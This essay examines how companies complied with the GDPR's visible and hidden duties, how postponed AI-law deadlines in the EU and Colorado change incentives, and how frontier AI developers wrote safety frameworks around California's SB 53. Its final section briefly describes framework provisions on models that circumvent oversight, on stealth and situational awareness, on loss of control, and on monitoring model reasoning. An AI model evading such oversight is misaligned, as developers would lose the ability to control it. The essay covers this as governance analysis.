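Investors can read a company's report on its financial controls, but only managers and auditors can examine the controls. By contrast, anyone with a web browser can check whether a company meets some of its duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data. Other GDPR duties concern databases that outsiders never see. Both kinds applied from the same day, so researchers can compare how companies responded to each.

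### Two years to prepare

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 but gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. From then on, regulators could fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. The table shows what some of the main duties could mean for an online shoe shop.

| Duty | What the shop does | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | Tells customers what data it collects, why, and what rights they have | Anyone |
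| Consent | Asks visitors before storing advertising cookies on their devices | Anyone |
| Data protection officer | Appoints someone to oversee its use of data | The regulator, and anyone if the notice names the officer |
| Processing records | Lists what it does with personal data | The regulator, if it asks |
| Breach reports | Tells the regulator about a leak within 72 hours of discovering it | The regulator, if the shop reports it |
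| Security | Protects customers' addresses, for example by encrypting them | Mostly insiders |
| Collecting and keeping less | Stops asking for birthdays it doesn't need, and deletes data when customers ask | Mostly insiders |

A *cookie* is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the same person later. The duty to ask before storing one comes from an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, but the GDPR raised the standard for consent. Visitors must now give it freely and actively, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

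The shop can easily show that it has the notice and the cookie request, but it could have excellent versions of both and still keep every address it has ever collected.

### The last month

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) found in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* that half of the websites with privacy notices updated them in the month before the GDPR deadline. They followed the 500 most popular websites in each EU country, 6,759 in total, from December 2017 to October 2018, and used archived copies to look further back. More than 60% of sites had not changed their notices in 2016 or 2017.

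Between January 2018 and the days after the deadline, the share of sites with a privacy notice rose from 79.6% to 84.5%, and the share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% to 62.1%. From June to November, each share grew by only about one percentage point. The average privacy notice grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018. The law requires notices to be concise, but it also requires them to cover more, which partly explains the added length.

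A *tracker* is software, usually from an outside company, that records what people do online, often across many sites. Degeling and colleagues found an average of 3.5 tracking services per site in January and no significant change by June. A few sites made larger changes, including 37 that began to wait for consent before tracking anyone.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, found a sharper reaction. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and counted each site's technology vendors, the outside companies that supply things like adverts, video and visitor statistics. A week after the deadline, sites used 15% fewer vendors, and three quarters of that fall came within two days of the deadline. By the end of the year vendor use had returned to its earlier level, although sites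 still used 6% fewer advertising vendors. Use of vendors that help with privacy compliance grew throughout and more than doubled.

The two studies may disagree on tracking because Degeling and colleagues compared January with June. Vendor use had been growing for years, so growth in the spring could have hidden a cut in late May. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) also describes a weakness of automated visits. A program that never clicks "accept" detects no trackers on a site that waits for consent, even if nearly every human visitor accepts and is then tracked. Such a site has improved, since the law requires it to wait for consent, but its visitors may notice little difference.

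Few companies seem to have been ready early. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 10% of firms in a 2018 Ponemon Institute survey expected to comply before May 2018. That figure leaves out firms that expected to finish in May itself, and the institute is a commercial research company whose surveys usually have corporate sponsors. The British government, which had less of a commercial interest in the answer, paid for DCMS's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2019* (2019). It reports that 38% of UK businesses had heard of the GDPR in the winter before the deadline, and 88% had a year later.

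In the later survey of 1,566 businesses, 30% said they had changed their cyber security because of the GDPR. Of those, 60% had written new policies or procedures, 15% had trained or informed staff, and 11% had changed their firewalls or system settings. So about 18% of all businesses wrote policies or procedures, and about 3% changed firewalls or settings. The interviewers didn't prompt respondents with a list, so some probably forgot to mention technical changes.

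The survey's longer interviews suggest that those proportions reflect something other than displacement. Some organisations had started to work on security only because of the GDPR. They tended to see security as protecting personal data, and had fewer technical controls than others. Since they had done little security work before, the law can't have displaced much of it, though it may have narrowed their idea of what security involves. Among all businesses, the share with a basic set of five technical controls rose from 51% to 56% in a year.

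### Banners without a choice

Most of the new cookie notices didn't do what the law required. In a sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018, 68% offered only a button to confirm and 27.8% offered no option at all, but 92.3% linked to a privacy policy (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019, *(Un)informed Consent*). A link is easy to add and costs the site nothing, while a working "reject" button may reduce its advertising income.

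Even the specialist tools often fell short. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 popular UK sites that used one of the five leading *consent management platforms*, which are ready-made pop-ups that websites buy or install. The researchers set three minimum conditions based on European law:

- visitors must do something specific to consent, such as clicking a button
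- rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything
- the site must not tick optional boxes in advance

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. About half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 16.8% counted visiting the site as consent. The true share of lawful pop-ups was probably lower, because the researchers didn't assess, for example, whether the explanations made sense. On an average site that described the companies involved, reading the descriptions would have taken about half an hour.

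These design choices strongly affect what people agree to. Utz and colleagues varied the notices shown to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. When visitors had to switch on each purpose themselves, fewer than 0.1% allowed all of them. Far more accepted when the options were already on. Notices at the bottom left of the screen got the most responses. A link to the privacy policy made no difference.

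In an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22–23 percentage points. The study had only 40 participants, all US residents and mostly students, but both experiments point the same way. A website can present a notice that passes a casual inspection and still get almost any answer its operator wants. Visitors meet this form of decoupling several times a day, and the EU's new AI transparency notices could have the same problem if nobody checks whether people notice or understand them.

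Displacement may not explain the bad banners, however. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that advertising prices fall by about half without cookies that identify the visitor, and they argue that strict compliance would have been expensive for websites even compared with the maximum fines. On that account, sites left out the "reject" button to protect their revenue, not because they lacked engineers to add it. AI developers rarely profit from agent misbehaviour in the same way, though they may lose customers if they limit what their agents can access.

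The research on manipulative design did have a later use. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the field, notes that the EU restricted such designs in a later law, the Digital Services Act, though it didn't reform the GDPR in response to the research.

### Work that took longer

Some of the duties that outsiders can't see seem to have had a larger effect, but mostly after the deadline. Demirer and colleagues used records from one of the largest cloud computing providers to compare EU firms with similar American firms that the law didn't cover, in a sample of more than 37,000 firms. Before the May 2018 deadline, the two groups followed the same trend. In the first year after it, EU firms stored 12.9% less data than the comparison implied, and in the second year 25.7% less. They also did 15.4% less computing in the second year, which suggests they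 were giving up data they had been using as well as old, unopened files.

The change extended well beyond websites. Manufacturers reduced their data storage most, by 40.4% in the second year, perhaps because they depended on data less than software companies did.

EU firms didn't necessarily delete a quarter of their data, since their storage may have kept growing, only more slowly than American firms' storage. The records also don't show whether the data were customers' addresses or machine readings, so some of the reduction may have done nothing for privacy. Firms could have moved data to other providers or their own servers, although the results were similar for firms that used only this provider. Even so, two years of records from tens of thousands of firms are much better evidence of a hidden practice than companies' own survey answers.

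The data on trackers partly support the same pattern. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared websites subject to the law with those outside it, using a sample of 294 sites from May 2017 to December 2019. Both groups added trackers, but sites under the GDPR ended up with about four fewer each, a reduction of 14.79%. The law may therefore have had a lasting effect despite the recovery that Johnson and colleagues observed, because vendor use would probably have kept rising past its old level without it. Miller and colleagues found the clearest reduction among trackers that collect and share personal data, but little effect on advertising trackers, where Johnson and colleagues had found the most lasting fall.

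Evidence on the remaining duties is thinner. Degeling and colleagues found that the share of privacy notices mentioning a data protection officer rose by about nine percentage points between January and May 2018. This shows that more sites had named an officer, but it doesn't show what those officers did. Processing records stay inside the company unless a regulator asks for them.

In late 2018, only 46% of UK businesses knew about the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, the same deadline that New York and Illinois will set for frontier developers to report incidents. By the year to January 2026, European regulators were receiving an average of 443 breach reports a day, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). That was 22% more than a year earlier, after several years with little growth. The rise could mean that companies had more breaches or that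 they had become better at noticing and reporting them, and the count alone can't show which.

### Fines and "reject" buttons

Regulators were slow to punish noncompliant cookie banners, although anyone could see them. Johnson and colleagues report that 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. The French authority, CNIL, issued the first fines for unlawful cookie practices in December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline. It fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

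A year later CNIL fined Google and Facebook again, for €150 million and €60 million, because their sites didn't offer a "reject" button next to the "accept" button. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used web archives to track changes on ordinary websites. About 16% more French sites had a reject button by March 2022, and another 22% added one by September, after Google had announced a new design for its own banner. The researchers found no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendations on cookies in 2020, or after its grace period for following them ended in March 2021. The fines on two famous companies seem to have persuaded many smaller ones, while the compliance deadline nine months earlier had little visible effect. The French sample is small, with only 81 sites that had a banner throughout.

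The study covers 11,364 websites across 30 European countries from September 2018 to September 2024. Among the 2,479 that displayed a banner throughout, the share with a reject button rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. These percentages are probably too low, both because the archives and software missed roughly half of all banners and because Nouwens and colleagues found some kind of "reject all" button on half of their UK pop-ups in 2019. The upward trend is more reliable because the same method produced every figure.

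Complaints also led websites to change. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian campaign group, challenged 500 websites that used the OneTrust platform, and 42% of them had fixed their problems by August. Official guidance may matter more than the number of cases. Reject buttons tended to be more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance on banners, and this correlation (0.62) was stronger than the one with enforcement cases (0.42). These correlations are weak evidence of cause, partly because countries that care about privacy may have both active regulators and careful websites. Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance, yet its rate of reject buttons was 43%, higher than France's. One of the study's authors works for CNIL, whose fine the study credits with much of the improvement.

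The study's findings on shared tools are less encouraging. The share of websites using a consent platform rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.29% in 2024, so the deadline helped create an industry. These platforms made it cheaper to have a banner, but website owners still decided its design, and the platforms didn't push them toward lawful ones. The reject button spread at a similar pace on sites that had built their own banners. In 2024, 55% of sites using the platform Cookiebot had a reject button, compared with 13% of those using Cookies Consent, a free tool.

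Fines for all kinds of GDPR violation totaled €5.88 billion by January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had issued €3.5 billion of that. A year later the total had passed €7.1 billion, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*, which compares this with £65 million in the UK. A few cases, such as the €1.2 billion fine on Meta in May 2023, account for much of the money. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were below €2,000.

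### Whether firms stopped at the banner

Companies may have done what outsiders could see and then stopped. They rewrote their website notices in the last month before the deadline, mostly left their tracking alone, and installed banners that often broke the law. Six years later, Dimova and colleagues' software still found no reject button on more than two thirds of the banners they followed. The British survey found far more new policies than new firewalls. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK government later concluded that complying with the GDPR "may only take organisations up to a certain point".

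The other reading is that the banner was the quickest thing to build, and that deeper work followed once regulators began to enforce the law. The spread of reject buttons after fines and complaints fits this reading, but the storage records fit it less well. EU firms began to store less data soon after May 2018, and the gap with firms elsewhere had doubled by March 2020, months before the first cookie fines. Firms in countries with stricter regulators seem to have cut storage slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The threat of fines and the cost of handling data under the new rules therefore seem to have been enough to make firms cut storage, though this took longer than building a banner.

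Neither reading shows that banners took effort away from the deeper work, because none of these studies recorded how staff spent their time. Demirer and colleagues provide a rough test. If building banners had occupied the staff who would otherwise have reduced data, firms with active websites should have cut their storage least. Firms that used the provider's web services cut storage more than other firms did. They may also have already held more personal data, so the comparison gives no sign of displacement but can't rule it out.

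## What happens when the deadline moves

The EU set the GDPR's start date two years ahead and kept to it, so even companies that started late knew when they had to comply. The AI Act's high-risk rules for software used in areas such as hiring and credit were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them by 16 months in a law that entered into force only six days before that date. Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it. A company that expects changes like these may have good reason to put off compliance work.

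### When waiting pays

Suppose a small company sells software that ranks job applicants. It can prepare for the rules now for €100,000. If the date slips and the standards change in the meantime, it will have to redo some of the work for another €20,000. Alternatively, it can wait. If the date holds, it will need consultants and overtime, and the work will cost €160,000. If the date slips, it can do the job later for €80,000, with finished standards and better tools. These are made-up figures, in thousands of euros:

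| | Date holds | Date slips |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 100 | 120 |
| Wait | 160 | 80 |

Let p be the chance of a postponement. On average, the two choices cost

prepare: 100(1 − p) + 120p = 100 + 20p

wait: 160(1 − p) + 80p = 160 − 80p

Waiting is cheaper when 160 − 80p is less than 100 + 20p, which happens when p, the chance of a delay, is above 0.6. A company that puts that chance at 50% should therefore start now, and one that puts it at 80% should wait.

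The threshold depends on how much a company loses by being late. If rushing also carries a one-in-four chance of missing the date and paying a fine of 80, waiting costs 180 when the date holds, and the threshold rises to about 67%.

The company can also split the work. Suppose 60 of the 100 goes on work that any standard would require, such as listing its systems and switching on logs. The other 40 goes on work that depends on the standards, such as deciding how to test accuracy, and all the rework falls on this part. If waiting changes the cost of both parts in the same proportions as before, it lowers the expected cost of the first part only when the chance of delay exceeds 75%, and of the second when it exceeds about 46%. If the chance is between those figures, the company should build the inventory and the logs now and leave the accuracy tests for later.

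An uncertain date can therefore have a similar effect to displacement, even if the company has plenty of staff. It delays the work whose requirements are least settled. For hiring software, that includes working out how often the software may be wrong. The only finished standard for high-risk systems covers quality management, so work on quality management is now less likely to need redoing.

If many companies wait to prepare, many will be unready, and their trade associations can point to this when they ask for more time. That makes a delay more likely, which makes waiting more attractive. Similarly, the SEC kept postponing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that small American companies have their controls audited until Congress exempted them, so those that waited never had to pay for the audit.

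### The EU's new dates

A company following the news could have raised its estimate of p several times before the date arrived.

| Date | Event | Time left until 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes a delay | 8½ months |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council backs a delay to fixed dates | Under 5 months |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament does the same, by 569 votes to 45 | About 4 months |
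| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | About 12 weeks |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the amendment | 9 days |

By late March a delay was very likely, but it wasn't yet law, so a cautious company would have had to keep working. If the figures above were right, a company that prepared early paid 120, while a competitor that waited would pay 80. Companies may remember that extra expense as the next deadline approaches.

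The official reason for the new dates was that the EU itself wasn't ready. According to the amending regulation, standards and guidance were late, and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The regulation concludes that these delays could have raised companies' costs too much to justify keeping the original date. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas. For systems in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than originally planned.

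The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the rules' start date to a Commission decision that enough standards, guidelines or similar tools were available. The rules would have applied six months after that decision for listed areas and 12 months after it for products. If the decision never came, they would have applied anyway on the two dates that are now law. For example, a decision on 1 February 2027 would have brought hiring software under the rules that August.

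Under this plan, the hiring-software company could have waited for the tools and still had six months, which would have removed much of the risk of rework. But it couldn't have scheduled backwards from a start date it didn't know. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's summary, pointed out that nobody could say when the standards or the decision would come. Six months is also short for a company that needs several months of logs. Tying the start date to the standards might have given companies whose employees help write them a reason not to hurry, though the final dates would have limited how much they could gain.

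Businesses disagreed about the conditional date. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, SMEunited, which represents small companies, thought it necessary to link the start of the rules to the standards. Two telecoms associations wanted the rules to apply only a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates instead. So did FESI, a sporting goods federation, whose position the European Outdoor Group describes as a call for legal certainty. Businesses may have disagreed because large companies have lawyers who can interpret a rule without a standard, while small companies would have to hire them.

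The European Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional start, and Parliament's committee report gave legal certainty and predictability as the reasons. They chose the Commission's latest possible dates instead, which ruled out an earlier start. The hiring-software company can plan for December 2027, and it won't have to comply sooner even if every standard is finished by the spring.

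*The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time*, published by VinciWorks, which sells compliance training, argued that fixed dates would end the era of "wait and see", but they will do so only if companies believe them. The original date was also fixed in law, and the EU could pass another amendment. In the recitals to the new regulation, EU lawmakers ask the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in due time, partly to avoid further delays. But the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first deadline. Parliament's committees had asked for it by 2 February. A company that doubts the standards will be ready in time could reasonably put the chance of another delay well above zero.

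### Launching before the date

The AI Act's legacy clause exempts systems already on the market, which gives companies another reason to track the deadline. The clause was in the original act, but the 2026 amendment clarified that the exemption depends on when the first unit reached the EU market.

Suppose two companies sell nearly identical hiring software. One makes its first lawful sale on 30 November 2027 and the other on 3 December. The first can keep selling the same design without the high-risk paperwork, tests or certification, while the second needs all of it from the start. If compliance costs €100,000, the second company could have spent almost that much to launch a week earlier and still saved money, though its product might not have been ready.

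The postponement delayed duties and also moved the cut-off, which is tied to the deadline. A system that first goes on sale in spring 2027 would have had to comply under the old date. Now it may never have to, as long as its design doesn't change significantly and it isn't intended for public authorities. The act's bans apply to systems of any age.

The exemption also discourages improvements. Suppose the company finds that its software ranks older applicants too low and that the best fix is to rebuild the model. If the rebuild counts as a significant change, the company has to pay the full cost of compliance. If compliance costs €100,000 and keeping the old model loses €40,000 of sales a year, keeping it is cheaper for the first two and a half years. Customers may not press for the change either, because the exemption also covers the employers who use the software.

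Without such a clause, employers might suddenly lose software they had bought lawfully, and a small provider might have to withdraw its only product. The clause may matter less for AI than for lifts or medical scanners, because many AI products change so often that they would soon lose the exemption. Much depends on how regulators interpret "significant". Parliament's culture committee wanted to delete both the new explanation of the clause and the postponement, but the final law kept them.

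The EU handled the marks on AI-generated content differently. Providers of older generators got four extra months to add them, after the Commission proposed six and Parliament three. Because the extension was temporary, providers gained very little by launching early.

### Colorado's three dates

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024, to protect consumers from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, lawmakers repealed that law and passed a new one that applies from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the change to criticism from industry, constitutional challenges and the recommendations of a state working group.

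The new act is narrower than the old one in some respects, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it that way. It concentrates on decisions that go against the consumer and excludes nine kinds of activity, including scheduling and fraud prevention. However, it covers a broader category of software, according to PYMNTS, which summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz. It can also apply when a person makes the final decision, if the software materially influenced it. Companies that had already sorted their software into "high-risk" and other systems for the first act had to do it again, unlike those that had waited.

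The attorney general's office published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, about ten weeks before the law applies. At the hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected to the short time for implementation, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for the duties under the rules to start at least 12 months after the final version. Failing that, it wanted a grace period or staged dates, with the most important duties first. Its example of a duty that should come early was human review, although that is much harder to do well than posting a notice.

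The attorney general's office kept the January date but told companies it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while they came into compliance. Crenshaw replied that the statement doesn't bind the office later, doesn't define those violations, and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber asked the office to write the policy into the rules if it couldn't move the date.

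A promise like this makes it cheaper to be late. If the hiring-software company believes the promise, it might do the work at a more normal pace after January, for 120 instead of 160. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the chance of a delay exceeds one third. If the company doesn't believe the promise, the threshold stays at 60%. Informal leniency may therefore lead the most trusting or least careful companies to wait while the cautious ones pay for the rush.

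The interim draft left real questions open, though the Chamber has an obvious interest in more time. Under the draft, a lender that uses software to screen loan applications would have to name each data broker or other source that supplied information about an applicant. The Chamber wanted it to name only categories of source. The lender might also have to give applicants, within 15 days, a list of third parties holding relevant data, while the Chamber wanted 45 days. A lender that designed its notices and databases in October could have had to rebuild them in December.

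The lawsuit by the AI company xAI was still pending after the replacement act passed, so a company deciding whether to prepare for January had to guess both what a court would do and what the attorney general would write.

### Whether the delay fixed anything

Critics of the EU's postponement include people who want stricter rules and people who want looser ones, but both groups think the delay left the underlying problem unsolved. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels only bought itself time. The European consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory object to the delay because they want the protections to apply sooner.

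The argument for the delay is that companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), said lawmakers had recognised that the act couldn't work effectively without standards, guidance and compliance tools. He added that companies would still depend on unfinished measures. Daniel Schnurr, of the think tank CERRE, also considered the longer timeline reasonable.

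This defence is strong for some duties and weak for others. The hiring-software company could have listed its risks, kept logs and tested for bias by August 2026 without a harmonised standard. It couldn't have known whether a regulator would accept its accuracy tests, and that doubt might be expensive for a small company. According to Niestadt, small companies told the Commission they wanted tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal changes. The delay helps them only if the tools arrive, and most of the standards were still unfinished in the autumn.

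The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The estimate doesn't show what companies will do with the money they save.

Postponing a deadline lowers the reward for easily evidenced work, at least for a while. Under the multitask model, hard safety work should then recover if the two kinds of work compete, and fall slightly if they help each other. Researchers could help test these hypotheses by comparing the budgets and staffing of companies that sell hiring or credit software with those of similar companies whose deadlines didn't move.

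One law firm's advice at the time points to a third possibility, that companies would move the effort to other duties with deadlines. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), White & Case told businesses that the extension didn't materially reduce the work required. It advised them to update their plans and give priority to duties that still applied from 2 August 2026, mainly on transparency. It also suggested checking whether the narrower definition of a safety component took any of their systems out of the high-risk category. The advice is reasonable, but only the recommendation to review safeguards against the newly banned sexual images would make a system safer. The advice also doesn't show what clients did, and some may have used the extra time to improve their products.

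The postponement is less informative about agent misbehaviour at the largest AI developers, because the dates that matter most to them didn't move. On the day the high-risk rules would have started, the Commission still gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

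## What AI developers and their customers built for the dates of 2025 and 2026

California's governor signed the state's frontier law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The largest AI developers then had 94 days before it applied. Developers date their frameworks, so anyone can check how soon after the laws the documents came out.

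### Publication dates and legal dates

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had a safety framework before California's law applied. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, listed the current version of each in November 2025. The table shows those versions and the next framework document each company published.

| Developer | Framework in November 2025 | Next document | Published | Distance from 1 January 2026 |
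|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 Dec 2025 | 13 days before |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 Dec 2025 | 2 days before |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 7 April 2026 | 14 weeks after |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 of the same | 17 April 2026 | 15 weeks after |
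| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | 21 weeks after |

Two companies clearly worked to California's deadline. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) came out on day 81 of the 94 that companies had to prepare, and xAI (2025) published its document with two days left. On the opening page, xAI declares that it complies with the California act. The timing resembles that of websites that rewrote their privacy notices in the last month before the GDPR took effect, although two companies are a very small sample.

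It is harder to tell whether legal deadlines prompted the other three. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new framework together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark, so the model's release explains the timing at least as well as any law does. Google revised a document it had already revised twice, and no legal deadline was near.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's official framework for California's law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice. It came out almost five months after California's law applied and about nine weeks before the EU could impose fines. Before publishing it, OpenAI may have relied on its older Preparedness Framework.

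Lawyers' advice to developers resembled ordinary project planning. JD Supra's *California SB 53* recommends forming a working group from the legal, AI research and security teams, doing a gap analysis, drafting a framework for the website, and briefing the board. The researchers' inclusion matters because, on the displacement view, compliance would use up their time. The advice doesn't show how many hours any company spent.

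### Why some companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a separate legal document. The table compares them, drawing mostly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Document | Status | Scale of harm it addresses | Main risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | The extreme end, such as threats to human existence | Chemical, biological and similar weapons; sabotage by a model; automated AI research |
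| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal | More than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
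| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal | More than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

The companies give similar reasons for keeping their voluntary policies separate from their legal documents. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to describe best practice as AI develops, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says the legal document applies the relevant parts of it to specific obligations. The law's definitions also don't match the older policies well. For example, OpenAI's voluntary policy can cover a model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold.

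A less flattering possible reason, which neither company mentions, is that a company takes a smaller legal risk if it makes its most ambitious promises outside its legal framework. California requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A company can also revise promises made elsewhere more freely. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five new versions between February and July 2026. If these changes had been made to a legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish each material one, with its reasons, within 30 days, which would have been inconvenient but not much of an obstacle.

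OpenAI's voluntary framework lists halting development among the responses to a model that reaches "Critical", the framework's highest capability level. OpenAI's legal document commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it. This commitment concerns release, and OpenAI judges what is acceptable. The legal document also sorts models into three tiers by their potential to escape human control, but does not list the safeguards each tier requires.

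Google kept a single framework, and so, apparently, did Meta and xAI. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed Google's choice in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considers the separation at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. A single document lets the public hold the company to everything in it. But if that makes every promise enforceable, the company's lawyers have a reason to weaken all of them.

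### What the laws seem to have added

Some of the new content is easy to trace to the laws because it copies their definitions. xAI's August 2025 document covered events that would cause more than 100 deaths, but its December document uses California's figure of 50. OpenAI's compliance document also uses 50, whereas its voluntary one refers to thousands of deaths.

The law seems to be why Anthropic and OpenAI list harmful manipulation as a risk. The term means using a model to distort what people believe or do on a large scale, for instance in an election. The EU's code of practice names four risks that a provider must always consider: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Both companies cover manipulation in their compliance documents, but it isn't among the main risks in their voluntary ones.

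It didn't supply a way to measure manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, gives no tiers for it, and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. Writing a paragraph about a risk is much quicker than learning to test for it, so this is roughly what one would expect a deadline to produce in its first year. These paragraphs might still lead to research, since each company must review its framework every year and decide whether "exploratory" is still good enough.

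The frameworks now also cover in more detail models that act against their developers and models that only the developer's own staff use. These topics are closer to the hard problem, and California's law addresses them directly, in what a framework must include and in the regular risk summaries that large developers send the state.

The companies responded in quite different depth:

- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control to its main risks. Meta also plans to assess the dangers of internal use regularly and, "as appropriate", send the authorities a summary. That closely matches the duty in California.
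- Google added a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can work out enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the remaining risk periodically, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.
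- OpenAI's legal document covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Apart from AI that improves itself, its tiers for loss of control are exploratory.
- Anthropic's legal document mainly covers models it has released. Some internal uses fall under the same process, and others under a separate one that Anthropic is still developing.
- xAI devotes one sentence to the subject: it reviews risks such as evading oversight before a model's "extensive rollout" inside the company.

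Google's version is the most developed of these, but the GovAI researcher calls the definition of the threshold vague and points out that it doesn't make clear which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold.

Practice may also lag behind the documents. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and that this testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Any danger from the model during that period would have come before the test results.

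The laws don't explain all of this. Models became much better at working on their own in those months, which gave companies other reasons to worry about internal use. Google's earlier versions already had an exploratory section on misalignment, the problem of a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The match between Meta's internal-use report and California's requirement is stronger evidence of the laws' influence, because a company worried only about safety would have no particular reason to send summaries to the authorities.

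### Frameworks that came before the laws

Most of these frameworks are older than the laws, which is the strongest objection to seeing them as products of a deadline. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to publish one. That month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025.

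The laws in turn followed what companies were already doing. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic claims some credit in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of its 2026 revision, which argues that the principles behind voluntary policies had informed the rules in California, New York and the EU.

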